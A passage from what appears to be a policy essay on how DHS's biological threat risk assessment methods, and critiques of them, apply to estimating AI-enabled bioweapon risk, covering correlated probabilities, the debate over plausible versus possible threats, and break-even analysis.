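The committee also said that the BTRA was too elaborate for the knowledge it was based on. It wanted a system that officials could run quickly to test new assumptions and data. Such a system would have been convenient for comparing vaccines in 2008, and it is close to a necessity for assessing AI. The tree for a single biological agent could need more than 5,000 probabilities, and asking experts to revise them takes months, by which time developers will have released new models.

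DHS's old position that experts should give a range of probabilities for each event looks better than it did. The committee argued that a single probability was enough, because only the averages affect the expected number of deaths. This is true if the uncertainties at different stages are independent. With AI they are probably related, since a model good enough to help with production is likely to help with planning and release as well.

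Suppose there is an even chance that AI raises the probability of success by half at all five stages of an attack, and an even chance that it helps at none. If analysts average each stage separately, every probability rises by a quarter, and a risk of 1 expected death a year becomes 1.25⁵, or about 3.1. But the risk is either 1, if AI does not help, or 1.5⁵, about 7.6, if it does, and the average of the two is about 4.3. Analysts who notice that AI's effects on the stages are linked can avoid this underestimate by adding a branch at the start of the tree for whether AI helps.

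Another recommendation was that DHS find a way to quickly assess newly recognized and poorly understood threats. The BTRA's list of 28 known agents leaves out any that nobody has designed yet. Its analysts could add an entry for an "AI-designed virus", but they would have to guess how it spreads, what it does to people and whether existing drugs work against it.

The committee also warned that red-teaming, by which it meant having people play the part of terrorists, only reveals weaknesses and does not directly help anyone choose between defenses. Much the same is true of red-teaming an AI model. A tester may find that a chatbot answers a dangerous question, and the developer can fix that, but nobody can use that finding to estimate expected deaths without knowing who would ask the question and what they could do with the answer.

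By 2024, DHS had long had terms for most of these problems. The committee asked for a set of defined technical terms, and the department published its first Risk Lexicon in September 2008. The second edition, by DHS (2010), has 123 terms. The additions include "normalized risk", "adaptive risk" and "threat shifting", which means that attackers change their plans in response to defenses. Even so, a second committee found in the same year that DHS was still using fixed probabilities for intelligent adversaries. With the lexicon, the CWMD Office did not have to invent a vocabulary for AI in 2024 and could have used the existing term to ask whether AI would cause threat shifting.

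Some criticisms of the earlier assessments hardly matter here. The error in the formula for repeated attacks has nothing to do with AI, and neither does the dispute over how to model the spread of a disease, unless the disease is new. Secrecy is less of a problem because the 2024 report is public. But the committee also wanted enough documentation for other scientists to check the work, and an assessment based on unpublished interviews does not provide it.

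### Possible and plausible threats

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation raised a more basic objection in 2008, that DHS neglected terrorists' actual intentions and abilities. It quoted the director of the National Counterproliferation Center, who told Congress in 2006 that a focus on technology alone could lead people to "speculate on nightmare scenarios that are not grounded in reality". The center traced the complaint to reports from 1999.

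Arnold and Mauroni (2026) have since made this argument about AI. In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, they argue that imagined attacks with AI-designed diseases are distracting the government from weapons that countries already have. April Arnold has worked on arms control agreements for 15 years, and Al Mauroni has worked on military defense against chemical and biological weapons for 40. They point out that Russia is using chloropicrin, a choking agent, in Ukraine and that China's military is rethinking biological warfare, while news coverage focuses on AI.

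They blame a loss of expertise. Congress ended an annual report on countering proliferation in 2013, and the Defense Department folded an advisory committee on the subject in 2019. Conferences where policy officials met technical specialists stopped after 2023. More recently, the Trump administration took steps to shrink or close several offices, including the CWMD Office and the FBI's directorate for weapons of mass destruction. As the specialists left, people from other fields took over the discussion, and officials who might have questioned their scenarios were no longer involved.

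Arnold and Mauroni write that the Defense Department's budget for chemical and biological defense has been nearly flat for 20 years. If officials add hypothetical weapons to the list and the budget stays the same, they have less to spend on protection against each existing weapon. They accept that the worries about AI "may be valid", but want the government to keep its attention on known weapons until it has a threat assessment, or some other framework for decisions, that goes beyond showing that something is possible.

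Arnold and Mauroni would also make more use of records of past incidents. The University of Maryland has a database of attempts by terrorists and other groups to use CBRN weapons, but the government stopped funding it in 2024, and the team can no longer afford to maintain it. Arnold and Mauroni suggest that AI companies pay for such work if they are serious about reducing risk. They also think Anthropic should add biological weapons experts to its council of national security advisers.

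This criticism applies only partly to the 2024 report. Weapons specialists led the work, and Arnold and Mauroni count their office among the losses. Callahan said the report was meant to be "clear eyed and not alarmist". But her office learned a great deal about the technology from AI companies and, as far as public accounts show, much less from intelligence analysts about who would use it. Arnold and Mauroni might also object to DHS's inclusion of laboratory accidents, since they complain that offices use vague words like "biothreat" to stretch their work beyond deliberate attacks.

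The best reply is that a record of past attacks can't include one that uses a new tool. Allison (2010), in *A Failure to Imagine the Worst*, recalled Condoleezza Rice's testimony that nobody could have imagined terrorists flying airliners into buildings. He wrote that statements about what people can imagine are "propositions about our minds, not about what is objectively possible". An official in August 2001 who planned only for attacks with good precedents would not have prepared for those of September 11.

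Brookings (2020), a research organization in Washington, described how planners often turn to "possibilistic" thinking when nobody can estimate the probabilities, as with future wars involving AI. They invent scenarios outside the expected ones and concentrate on the impact. This guards against surprise, but it has no obvious stopping point, because planners can always imagine another terrible scenario. Arnold and Mauroni object to this open-endedness.

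A better argument for acting early is that vaccine factories and DNA screening take years to set up. If officials wait for evidence that would satisfy a skeptic, the defenses may not be ready before an attack. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) wants the government to build several layers of defense before AI-enabled weapons become "undeniably advanced" or, worse, somebody proves that they work.

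There is also some evidence that people are trying. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases of users who hid which country they were in while asking Claude for help with making pathogens or toxins more harmful. Kaelber (2026) wrote in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that this intensified the debate over whether to slow AI down. The cases make the threat less hypothetical, but a user may hide a location for other reasons, such as living where Anthropic does not offer its service, and scientists sometimes have legitimate reasons to study more harmful pathogens. For the event tree, the cases provide some evidence about how often people make a first attempt, but none about how often they succeed.

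Arnold and Mauroni's opponents make the stronger case on whether to wait for precedents. But they have not answered the demand for a framework that compares AI with other threats, and DHS promised something very similar in June 2024. The department could start without an exact probability. Its 2010 lexicon lists break-even analysis, in which analysts work out how likely an event would have to be for a defense to be worth its cost.

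Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one program would save 100,000 lives if an AI-enabled epidemic occurred, and another program with the same cost saves 20 lives a year from ordinary chemical accidents. The epidemic program saves more lives on average if the chance of such an epidemic is above 20 in 100,000, or one in 5,000, each year. Officials could then debate whether the chance is higher or lower than that, which is easier than agreeing on a figure. This would still be hard to settle, because an epidemic with a one in 5,000 chance each year would most likely not appear in decades of records.
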